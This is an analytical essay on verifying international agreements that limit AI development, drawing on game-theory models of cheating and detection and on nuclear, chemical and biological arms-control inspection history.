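The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but, at least in this example, both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. An observer who looked only at the two countries' AI systems would see no warning, because the gap between the systems would be as wide as on the first day.

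In Gan's model, a violation becomes decisive when the follower overtakes the leader, and exceeding a training ceiling gains the cheater nothing by itself. Inspectors therefore have months to find the violation, even though a large cluster could exceed the ceiling within days.

Several changes to the agreement would move the date:

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
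|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Responding takes one month | 14.8 |
| Responding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer. Gan supposes that, while both countries comply, it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the payoff from cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating then becomes slightly less tempting and monitoring slightly more worthwhile, which together reduce the shortest workable window to 5.4 months. The inspectors would also have to check the safety research, but the benefit remains as long as this adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

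Halving the cost of monitoring doubles the rate that the countries can afford, so a window of about 3.4 months is enough. Cooperation then lasts until month 31.8, when too little of the scheduled pause remains for a cheat to catch up. This is a strong argument for spending money on cheaper verification before an agreement begins. Delay in responding also matters, because two months of argument over how to respond would shorten the agreement by eight months.

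An agreement that stopped the growth of compute would also stop this trend, but probably not the one described in the last section, in which better algorithms make a fixed stock of hidden chips more useful every year.

### Rivals who are nearly level

The follower in the main example is slow to catch up because it does little research of its own. Gan estimates that this research is equivalent to what the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute. A follower that was still six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The agreement could never start at the original cost, but it could at half that cost, because the catch-up time of 4.4 months is longer than the 3.4 months needed.

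If the two countries are exactly level, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead immediately, and no amount of monitoring can prevent that. An agreement then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. Gan measures the lead in months of the progress a full-speed programme would have made without a pause.

| The two countries | Response window at the start, in months | Last month in which cooperation holds |
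|---|---|---|
| Six months apart, follower mostly copies | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Six months apart, follower relies on its own research | 6.0 | Never holds |
| Six months apart, equal compute | 4.4 | Never holds |
| Level, a 9-month lead is decisive | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Level, a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Level, an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |

The time available for detection also shrinks faster when rivals are evenly matched. Two years into a pause, a cheat with four times the research capacity could make twelve months' worth of progress in 3.9 months, while the follower in the main example would still need 5.7 months to catch up.

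The participant leading in AI is usually reluctant to stop while it is ahead, but a clear lead gives it time to detect cheating by a rival. If it waits until the rival has caught up, it may be more willing to negotiate, but it may also be less able to rely on the agreement because it would have less time to detect cheating.

### How much rests on the assumptions

Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and the results depend heavily on them. Some government might think fears of an AI catastrophe are a hoax. With every chance of catastrophe set to zero to reflect that view, Gan's formulas give payoffs of 2.8 for a mutual pause, 4.2 for successful cheating and 2.2 for a race. Detection would then have to be 70% likely to deter that government, which takes 0.10 findings a month over a 12-month window. But the government would pay for verification that produces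 no more than 0.022 findings a month, because it would value the pause only 0.6 more than a race. Both countries have to accept the agreement, so one such government would prevent it.

Deterrence can also fail when the leader believes a race would be very dangerous, because it would rather keep waiting than race, even after catching the follower cheating. In one test, Gan uses the risks from the scenario that supplied much of his model, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader's threat to race becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and cooperation holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, cooperation holds for about three days.

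The date of 18.9 months is therefore useless as a forecast. The reason for the shrinking window is more robust, because it depends only on the gap staying fixed while the capacity to close that gap grows. Gan found that in every case he tried that began with a window, the window was shorter after two years.

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with unknown payoffs for decades. Avenhaus and Krieger write in *Inspection Games over Time* (2020) that in many applications analysts can estimate payoffs only very roughly or not at all. They recall a dispute at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) over whether one target detection probability could serve for several states with different incentives. The statistician Carl Bennett said the administrators were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". A treaty that named 32%, or any other figure, as sufficient for every party would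 invite the same criticism.

Inspectors in Gan's model never accuse an innocent country. Suppose instead that an honest country has a 10% chance of a false alarm during the window, and that a false alarm restarts the race just as a real finding would. The value of complying then falls from 2.5 to 2.35, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 32% to 39%. If the chance of a false alarm is 30%, the required chance of detection is 52%. More sensitive monitoring can therefore weaken an agreement if it produces too many false accusations.

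Avenhaus found that false alarms can also encourage cheating. Because a false alarm against an honest state does harm, an inspector who expects compliance is tempted not to inspect, and a state that expects no inspection is tempted to cheat. His solution is for the inspector to commit publicly to inspecting every time and to announce in advance what rate of false alarms it will accept. The state's best response is then to comply. For an AI agreement, this favours fixed rules over leaving each government to decide how suspicious to be.

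Gan counts the money and effort that monitoring takes but not the secrets it might expose. Suppose each country also lost 0.5 in security by accepting inspectors, a third of what it gains from cooperating. The most monitoring it would pay for would fall to 0.037 findings a month, and cooperation would end before month six.

The example also assumes that the follower wins if it overtakes the leader during the pause. But even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing until the pause ends, the leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts, at month 39.6. The follower overtakes it but then falls behind because it has nobody left to copy. Cheating helps the follower only if it can use its temporary lead, perhaps for a cyberattack or to coerce the leader. A government that thought all that mattered was who first reached AI better than top experts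 would have much less reason to fear this follower.

Finally, Gan's model assumes that a cheat secretly runs its entire normal research programme. The hidden projects that worry the AI Futures Project would use a much smaller share of a country's chips. They would take longer to catch up, giving inspectors more time, but would also be harder to find. The model has a single detection rate, so it can't represent this trade-off.

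### What should inspectors aim to catch?

The IAEA's safeguards glossary calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". The agency assumes that better detection deters more, and it gives inspectors practical goals for quantity and timeliness.

The quantity goal depends on the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors at a facility try to check enough to conclude that nobody has diverted that much or more over an accounting period, without having to account for every gram.

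The timeliness goal concerns a sudden diversion. How quickly inspectors need to detect one depends on how long it would take to turn the material into parts for a bomb:

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of these materials | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 1–3 months |
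| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months |

These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. Inspectors can then visit a store of low-enriched uranium less often than a store of plutonium.

An AI agreement could set similar goals. Its significant quantity would be the number of missing chips that could support a dangerous project, and its conversion time would be how long those chips would take to produce a decisive lead. Like the IAEA's goals, these should cover both sudden diversion, such as removing a whole shipment at once, and slow diversion, such as falsely reporting a few chips as broken every week for a year.

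The nuclear figures can stay fixed for decades because the physics of plutonium doesn't change. An AI agreement would have to revise its figures as algorithms improved and compute grew. In Gan's example, a timeliness goal of twelve months would have to fall to less than six months within two years.

Inspectors can also detect violations sooner by being unpredictable. Avenhaus and Krieger analyse a site that has a thorough check at the end of each year and one extra inspection in between. If the operator can see whether the extra inspection has happened before deciding when to cheat, it can expect a violation to go undetected for six months. If it can't see this, as might be the case with remote sensors, the inspectors can reduce that to 4.4 months without any more inspections. The calculation assumes that an inspection always exposes a violation already under way, which may not be true of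 checks on AI chips.

### Making the first move worth less

The formula for the break-even chance of detection assumes that a cheat who gets caught is no better off than if both countries had raced from the start. In practice, the cheat may keep a head start. If that raises its payoff after detection from 1.0 to 2.0 in Gan's example, the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 32% to 58%. If the payoff rises to 2.5, even certain detection won't deter it, because a cheat who gets caught does as well as a country that complied.

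Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of their series on hardware-enabled guarantees, make this head start the main test of an agreement's stability. They set the value of keeping the present balance of power at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. The first country to defect compares the certainty of 1 with

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning after defecting first

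If winning a race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, and the race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a country gains by defecting only if doing so gives it more than a 74% chance of winning. When detection is fast, both countries resume racing at almost the same time, so the defector's chance of winning stays close to 50%. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement could be stable under reasonable assumptions.

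Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this result is sensitive to the value of winning. If winning is worth 2, a 56% chance of winning is enough to justify defecting. If it is worth more than about 2.2, a state would defect even if its rival noticed immediately, because an even chance in an open race would be worth more to it than the agreement. They say that a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount might value winning at between 2 and 10. Faster detection can't deter such a state unless the state also sees a greater risk of catastrophe.

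Aarne and Petrie's argument also affects what the monitoring hardware should do. Chips could report violations without preventing them, or they could block forbidden work. If chips only report violations, a country gains little by cheating because its rival can immediately use its own chips to respond. If chips block forbidden work, a country that secretly found a way around the restriction could use all its chips while its rival's were still locked. Aarne and Petrie therefore think agreements based on reporting would probably be more stable, unless a country could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules.

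A drawback of reporting is that both countries would keep large stocks of unrestricted chips, and if the agreement collapsed, they could immediately use all of them for the most dangerous kinds of development.

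## Why might an honest state refuse inspection?

Inspectors looking for forbidden AI training will also see other things, some of which could help a rival. In Gan's example, counting even modest harm from exposed secrets was enough to end cooperation before the sixth month. A state can always relieve its rival's fear of cheating by letting inspectors look wherever they like. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) set out to explain why states rarely do this, and they argue that the risk of exposing secrets is the main obstacle to limiting weapons.

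### Too little access and too much

The model has two states, a host that might secretly arm and a monitor that wants to check on it. If the monitor expects the host to arm, it can attack, impose sanctions or build up its own forces, all of which are costly. A deal avoids those costs, and the monitor gives the host some of the savings as a reward for not arming. The monitor stops the reward if it catches the host cheating.

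The host must stand to lose more than it gains by cheating. Leaving out the model's discount for later payoffs, this means

chance that cheating comes to light × savings from the deal ≥ chance that arming succeeds × gain from the weapons − cost of trying

Suppose, for illustration, that the deal saves 2, and that an attempt to arm costs 0.1 and has a 10% chance of bringing a gain of 15. The right-hand side is then 1.4, so cheating must come to light at least 70% of the time. In the model, a successful attempt reveals itself, which accounts for 10%, so monitoring has to catch two-thirds of the other attempts. If the gain were only 8, catching 28% of them would be enough. A few hidden warheads would matter less if a treaty already allowed a capable state a hundred nuclear weapons, which is why Coe and Vaynman say that such a treaty needs less monitoring than one allowing none.

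The access must also be safe for the host. Inspectors who visit its bases may learn how to attack them, and the monitor may then prefer an attack to the deal. The host can foresee this, and could throw the inspectors out and start arming. To keep both sides from these alternatives, the deal has to satisfy

monitor's gain from what inspectors learn + host's temptation to arm ≤ savings from the deal

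With a temptation of 1.4 and savings of 2, a deal is possible only if what the inspectors learn is worth at most 0.6 to the monitor. Visits that catch roughly two-thirds of attempts would allow a deal if they revealed information worth 0.3, but not if they revealed information worth 1, even though both states would be better off with a deal.

Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed only whether the host was complying, some deal would always be possible, however fast the host could arm. This is more hopeful than Gan's result, partly because Gan's model includes a cost for monitoring, which theirs treats as negligible. Their model also leaves out the civilian value of whatever the agreement limits. They note that the great powers between the world wars could have made tanks easier to police by banning all motor vehicles, but would have had to give up cars and lorries. Halting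 all large AI training runs would likewise make inspection easier, but would sacrifice the civilian benefits of those runs.

### Three arms races

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them when sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it had weapons to hide.

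Coe and Vaynman think that if inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive ones and there would have been no war in 2003. The claim about the war is harder to accept, because the US government had spent years trying to remove Saddam and might not have stopped on learning that he had disarmed. Iraq was not innocent either, since it had concealed most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected.

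Britain between the world wars is an example of an honest state with something to hide. France wanted inspections to verify any limits on land and air forces. Britain resisted because inspectors would have discovered how few military supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had guaranteed France against German attack, and the guarantee would have lost its value if France had known about the shortage. The powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

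During the Cold War, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it couldn't accept them on its own territory. In a second round of talks that began in 1985, negotiators found a narrower method. At one Soviet factory that also made permitted missiles, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing its design. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals objected to inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

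That second round began in the year Mikhail Gorbachev took power. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. If so, a state that refuses inspection may accept it after a change of government.

These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

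### Silos, fermenters and AI clusters

Some technologies are much easier to inspect safely than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains this with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how it is developed, where it is deployed and how quickly it could be converted from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and a close look reveals more secrets when integration is high.

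Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies. They found almost no agreements on those whose military and civilian uses looked alike and which were highly integrated into both sectors, such as drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites. They call this combination the "dead zone".

| Technology | Can observers tell forbidden use from permitted use? | What else might inspectors learn? | Result |
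|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Usually, from satellite images | Little about other forces | Treaties from the 1970s |
| Nuclear fuel plants | Not without inspection | Little outside the nuclear industry | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Biotechnology | Often not, even from inside | Secrets of medicine, farming and biodefence | Treaty without inspections |
| AI training clusters | Not from outside | Secrets of industry, armies and intelligence agencies | No treaty |

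Nuclear power is an encouraging precedent. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal industrial secrets. But they also saw that inspections would make a Soviet attack less likely by showing Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb. They accepted the risk of espionage because the nuclear industry was separate enough from the country's defences.

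The failure to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention is a warning for AI agreements. As War on the Rocks points out, the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. The Soviet Union had secretly violated the convention, and negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol to add inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk.

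Ordinary politics, including a dispute over export controls, also contributed. Harack and colleagues add that the great powers had less reason to insist on verification because they doubted secret biological weapons would seriously threaten them. Governments that think a secret AI project could be decisive would probably both want and fear inspectors more than governments did in 2001.

Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall in the "dead zone", where inspections thorough enough to detect violations would expose too many other secrets for states to accept them. Their evidence is indirect, because their data cover complete weapons and leave out components such as microprocessors. They also have military AI systems in mind, whereas the agreements proposed for frontier AI would limit large training runs. A cluster of 100,000 chips is hard to hide, but inspectors inside the building would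 still struggle to tell whether it was being used for permitted or forbidden work, since the same chips can do both. The chips can also do a good deal of secret work that no treaty covers.

Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on changes in the rockets. Military missiles moved into underground silos, while the rockets for space missions grew larger and stayed on open launch pads. An AI treaty could encourage a similar separation, for instance by favouring chips that have one model built in and can't train another.

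Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states control what others do with AI instead of what they build. This would need much less access, but they concede that states could respond to a violation only after it had done its damage. That makes the approach a poor substitute for anyone who fears that the first violation will be decisive.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two countries had to agree on how many times a year inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. Moscow offered three visits and Washington wanted seven.

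Both numbers came out of bargaining. According to TIME, Washington had suggested 20 in 1960. Moscow had offered three that year, then withdrew the offer in 1961, saying the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that in late 1962 Soviet officials spoke with the American negotiator Arthur Dean without an interpreter and came away believing he would accept two to four. Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten.

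Seismology could not settle how many inspections a test ban needed. Suppose that 50 tremors in a year were ambiguous and one of them was a bomb test. Three random inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it, and seven a 14% chance. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but either quota would leave some doubt, and each government had to decide how much to accept. The Harvard Crimson argued in March that by asking for only seven, Washington had tacitly admitted that a treaty needed very few inspections, and that Moscow now seemed to think three would not harm it.

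In a *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, proposed a way around the dispute over how many inspections to allow. The United States would accept three a year for the whole Soviet Union, plus two that it could use only in the Kuril Islands, where about 38% of Soviet earthquakes occurred and there were no important military installations. He thought this would deter secret nuclear testing about as well as five inspections anywhere in the country, while exposing hardly any more Soviet secrets than three. Another 35% of the earthquakes occurred in Kamchatka, mostly well south of a missile test range. If the extra inspections covered Kamchatka too, the negotiators could exclude its naval base.

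In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. The treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed on 5 August banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

### What an AI inspection could give away

An AI treaty could produce the same kind of argument about how many chips to count, sites to visit or computations to recheck. Each check answers a question about compliance and may answer others that the host would prefer to leave open:

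| What inspectors examine | What they want to know | What else they might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Whether any are missing | How fast the state could mobilise its computing power, and where to attack it |
| Power use and breakdowns | How much computing took place | Bottlenecks and unreliable sites |
| Workloads and network traffic | Whether the chips were training a model | Which sites do military or intelligence work |
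| Training code | Whether the methods are permitted | A laboratory's most valuable trade secrets |
| Dates and sizes of training runs | Whether each run stayed within its limit | The pace of research and the timing of the next model |
| The finished model | What it can do | Its weights, which a thief could use immediately |

A state that is behind has as much to protect as one that is ahead. A government that has exaggerated its stock of chips would be as reluctant to let inspectors count them as Britain was to reveal what it had. If inspections showed two rivals that they were nearly level, both might also take more risks, as Emery-Xu and colleagues' model predicts.

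Records that look harmless can also reveal sensitive information when combined. War on the Rocks gives the example of routine compliance reports, which could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially alongside satellite images, job advertisements and power data. The host state has to consider what a rival might learn by using future AI systems to analyze records handed over today.

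A more basic fear is that monitoring equipment will do something other than monitor. Bruce Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) quotes a report that China's cyber regulator had summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with its H20 chip. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence. Several of Schneier's readers doubted that a remote shutdown would work in a data centre that blocked outside signals.

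China's accusation matters for verification even if it was false. American legislators had recently proposed that exported chips be able to confirm their location, which is similar to the location checks in some verification schemes. An inspector could use this feature to find missing chips, but to the Chinese government it looked like a foreign power's tracking device inside its data centres. Beijing may also have been using the complaint as leverage in a trade dispute, but it would have a legitimate reason to refuse such chips under a treaty unless its own engineers could check them.

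### Ways of showing less

The INF factory sensor and Wiesner's plan for the Kurils were both forms of managed access. Managed access works well when inspectors need to answer only a narrow question, such as whether a missile is of the banned type. At a declared data centre, inspectors could count chips with the cables and screens covered.

Sites that the host wants to close completely are the hardest to deal with. Coe and Vaynman note that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided comprehensive monitoring of civilian nuclear sites but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. They defend this gap because a deal with perfect access might have been too dangerous for Iran to accept. But the deal did cover the large plants needed to make uranium for a bomb, whereas a covert AI project could do all its work inside one closed base if it could get the chips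 there.

Inspectors from a neutral body could see everything and report only whether the host was complying. That works if both sides trust the body to be impartial and to keep out spies. The CIA infiltrated the inspections in Iraq, so a government could reasonably doubt that the body would keep spies out.

With confidential computation, machines check the records and inspectors see only the verdict. Harack and colleagues point out that a check that revealed nothing beyond compliance might involve no trade-off. War on the Rocks adds that the host should be able to confirm what the equipment collected, kept and passed on, and calls it conjecture whether this could work against a determined state. The method also needs a declared site with the equipment already installed, so somebody would still have to enter an unmarked building on an army base if that were where covert training was suspected.

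Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive sites where possible. The AI Futures Project's plan, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, would move nearly all chips into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. Data centres built for this purpose would have fewer unrelated secrets nearby.

Armies and intelligence agencies will still want AI chips of their own. If the treaty exempts their data centres, the exemption has to be very small. The AI Futures Project thinks a competent covert Chinese project could divert as much as half a percent of the world's AI compute, so an exemption of that size would leave as much compute uninspected as such a project could hide. If the treaty covers these data centres, inspectors need to know their locations, which are military secrets. Harack and colleagues propose monitoring devices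 that would report on the chips without revealing where they are. But inspectors who don't know where the chips are can't visit to check the devices for tampering, so the scheme would depend heavily on the devices being hard to tamper with.

### Publishing the research instead

The AI Futures Project would have laboratories publish many of their secrets instead of protecting them. Under "total research transparency", laboratories would release their training code and algorithms but keep model weights and some data secure. Rivals could then see what everyone was working on and negotiate bans on anything that alarmed them.

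An evaluator at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier models, supports making AI research open in Planned Obsolescence. When METR recently assessed several AI companies, it had to tie each question to a specific risk, and the companies could redact whatever information they chose. A friend of the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door. If the research were open, outsiders could check compliance by looking at it. The evaluator acknowledges that openness would also wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and give up much of the United States' lead over China.

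Open research would also help a covert project. The estimates given earlier of how much declared progress such a project could use come from one of the plan's authors, who compared three regimes. The calculation assumes that half of progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute, which a thief obtains by stealing the weights:

share of progress leaked = ½ × share of algorithms and data leaked + ½ × share of weights leaked

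| Regime | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | Total progress leaked | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total transparency: almost all research is public | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency: isolated auditors see everything and publish redacted reports | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security: isolated auditors send out almost nothing | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

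(The original table labels the first column of figures as the share defended, but the totals work only if it is the share leaked.)

One person guesses that moving from total to filtered transparency would reduce the leak by about a third, but would also more than halve what the public learned about safety. The plan allows the larger leak on the expectation that a covert project would have too few chips to make good use of it. Under a halt, where a hidden project only has to pass a fixed level, the same leak would be much more dangerous. One critic adds that new techniques could make existing open-weight models dangerously capable.

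Publication would not reveal a project that a government had never declared, or make a military data centre safer to inspect. A leader who, like Trump, doesn't want to open up to a rival while ahead would also find it hard to accept. Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan's authors give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

### Does a refusal imply guilt?

How much a refusal reveals depends on how often an honest host would refuse too. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a site hides a violation, and that a guilty host would turn inspectors away 90% of the time. The figures for honest hosts below are again only illustrative:

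| Site | Chance that an honest host refuses | Chance of a violation, given a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency's data centre | 60% | 14% |
| Commercial data centre with few secrets | 5% | 67% |

A refusal barely changes the odds of a violation at the intelligence agency, but at the commercial site it makes one more likely than not. A government planning to cheat can work this out too, and would have good reason to hide its chips where a refusal looks natural. Saddam's palaces were sensitive for reasons unrelated to weapons, but they were also large enough to hide a weapons programme. Officials should therefore be more suspicious of such places from the start, even though a refusal there adds little to that suspicion.

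The host's response to a safer offer is better evidence. If it turns down a full inspection but suggests a neutral team, a narrower route through the building or a check that releases only a verdict, it is behaving as a state with unrelated secrets would. If it rejects every version, including ones that would expose almost nothing, fear of espionage becomes a weak explanation, but others remain. Wiesner couldn't tell whether Khrushchev was driving a hard bargain, faced opposition at home or simply didn't want a test ban. If Khrushchev had refused even the extra inspections in the Kurils, he could hardly have cited spying as the reason, but his refusal wouldn't have shown that he was testing bombs there.

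## How does a suspicion become a finding?

Besides a refused inspection, officials might suspect covert training because a shipment of chips never reached its declared site, a building draws more power than its owner can explain, or a group of researchers has dropped out of sight. Any of these could have an innocent explanation, so an agreement needs a way to finish checking them before the accuser loses patience and acts alone.

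### What an alarm is worth

Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that a rival has a covert project. Their monitoring then raises an alarm of a kind that goes off in 80% of cases where there is a project and in 10% of cases where there isn't. Out of 1,000 such cases, 50 would involve a project, and 40 of those would set off the alarm. The other 950 would be innocent, but 95 of them would set it off too. This gives

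chance of a project after one alarm = 40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

The rival is still probably innocent, because innocent cases were so much more common to begin with. A second alarm with the same error rates, independent of the first, would go off in 32 of the 40 guilty cases and 9.5 of the 95 innocent ones:

chance of a project after two alarms = 32 ÷ (32 + 9.5) ≈ 77%

Alarms are seldom independent, because whatever causes one false alarm may well cause another. A new bitcoin mine, for example, could set off one alarm based on power records and another based on infrared images. Suppose the chance of a covert project is 30% after the first alarm, and a second alarm follows 50% of false first alarms and 90% of true ones. The second alarm then raises the chance to only 43%. If two intelligence agencies relied on the same informant, the second report adds no evidence, so the chance stays at 30%.

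The probability of a hidden project before the alarm matters as much as the quality of the alarm. If only one suspicious building in a thousand hides a project, the same alarm raises the probability for a particular building from 0.1% to 0.8%, and checking all thousand would produce about 100 false alarms. Even for a whole country, a 10% chance of a false alarm each year means a 65% chance of at least one in ten years. A long-lasting agreement would therefore need a way to handle many suspicions about parties that had done nothing wrong.

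### From a question to a verdict

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, sets out a detailed procedure for resolving suspicions, and Scher and colleagues borrowed from it for the MIRI draft. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the convention under a council of 41 member states. The MIRI draft also has a council, but its only members at first would be the United States and China.

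| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft | What the accuser needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private query | Answer due within 10 days | Acknowledgement due within 36 hours, explanation within 5 days | A doubt |
| Request through the council | Council passes it on within 24 hours; answer due within 10 days | Council may order documents and closed technical meetings; no deadline | A doubt |
| Challenge inspection | Any state may demand one, with 12 hours' notice | Any party may request one; the council must agree; access due within 24 hours | The information behind the concern (convention) or "credible information" (draft) |
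| Report | Due 30 days after the inspection | No deadline | Nothing more; inspectors report what they found |
| Decision | Two-thirds of the council | Unanimous council | No stated standard of proof |

A private query takes little effort and can be as informative as a second alarm. Suppose that an innocent party can produce records that explain an anomaly 90% of the time, while a guilty one can fake them 20% of the time. If the probability of guilt is 30% beforehand, a convincing answer lowers it to 9% and a failure to give one raises it to 77%.

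A request for data is most useful at a declared site with a traffic-hashing gateway, because officials can check whether the data the owner provides match the recorded hashes. A hidden site has no such record, so officials would have to ask for purchase orders, chip serial numbers or electricity bills, all of which a government can forge. Under the convention, the council can also have a group of experts examine the evidence and write a factual report before anyone visits.

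An accuser doesn't have to go through these steps in order. Members of the convention should first try to settle doubts by talking, but any of them can demand an inspection at once. A state that thinks the evidence may soon disappear would have good reason to skip the talks.

Neither text explains how sure the council must be before it finds a violation. One way to set a standard is to compare the two possible mistakes. Acting makes sense when

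chance of a violation × harm from ignoring a real one > chance of innocence × harm from acting against an innocent party

If ignoring a real violation would be ten times as bad as inspecting an innocent site, an inspection is worthwhile when the chance of a violation is above 9%. If a penalty would harm an innocent party as much as ignoring a real violation would harm everyone else, that chance has to exceed 50%. A single alarm in the example above would justify an inspection but not a penalty.

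In practice, governments will disagree about both the harms and the odds. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the War on the Rocks article that set out the warning agreement discussed earlier, gives an example from the debate over banning nuclear tests. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off inside a large cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheat and concluded that nobody could verify a ban. Supporters stressed how hard this would be to do and what would happen to a state that was caught.

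### The inspection nobody has requested

A challenge inspection under the convention is hard to block. Once the council receives a request, it has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of the 41, must vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

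The host can still delay the inspection once the inspectors arrive. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006) lists the maximum time for each stage. The team must reach the site within 36 hours of entering the country, but arguments over the perimeter can keep it outside until 108 hours after entry. It then has 84 hours to inspect. In the slowest case, the visit ends eight and a half days after the first notice.

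That delay would matter a great deal at a site suspected of covert training. The host must start monitoring the exits within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, and the inspectors join the monitoring when they reach the site, so it would be hard to drive thousands of chips away. But the operator could erase the disks in much less than 108 hours. The unregistered cluster would still be a violation in itself under the MIRI draft, but under Daley's warning agreement, finding machines with erased disks wouldn't prove that an undeclared run had taken place.

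No state used the procedure between the convention's entry into force in 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), even though states have made accusations. Cuba, for example, has accused the United States of breaking the convention at Guantanamo Bay. The OPCW's staff can't start an investigation themselves. Only member states can, as the organisation's director-general told its council (OPCW, 2025).

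An accuser may hesitate because it has to reveal some of its evidence, the accused may demand an inspection in return, and a clean result would embarrass the accuser and seem to clear the accused. States have preferred less confrontational missions, and the OPCW has sent teams to Syria, Iraq, Ukraine and other countries without any state requesting a challenge inspection. The right to request one may still have deterred some violations, but nobody can measure that.

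States can also neglect the preparations for a procedure that nobody uses. By May 2025, 51 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 members had not told the OPCW where an inspection team should enter their country, and 107 had not given it any information about radio frequencies.

### Why a clean inspection can't clear a country

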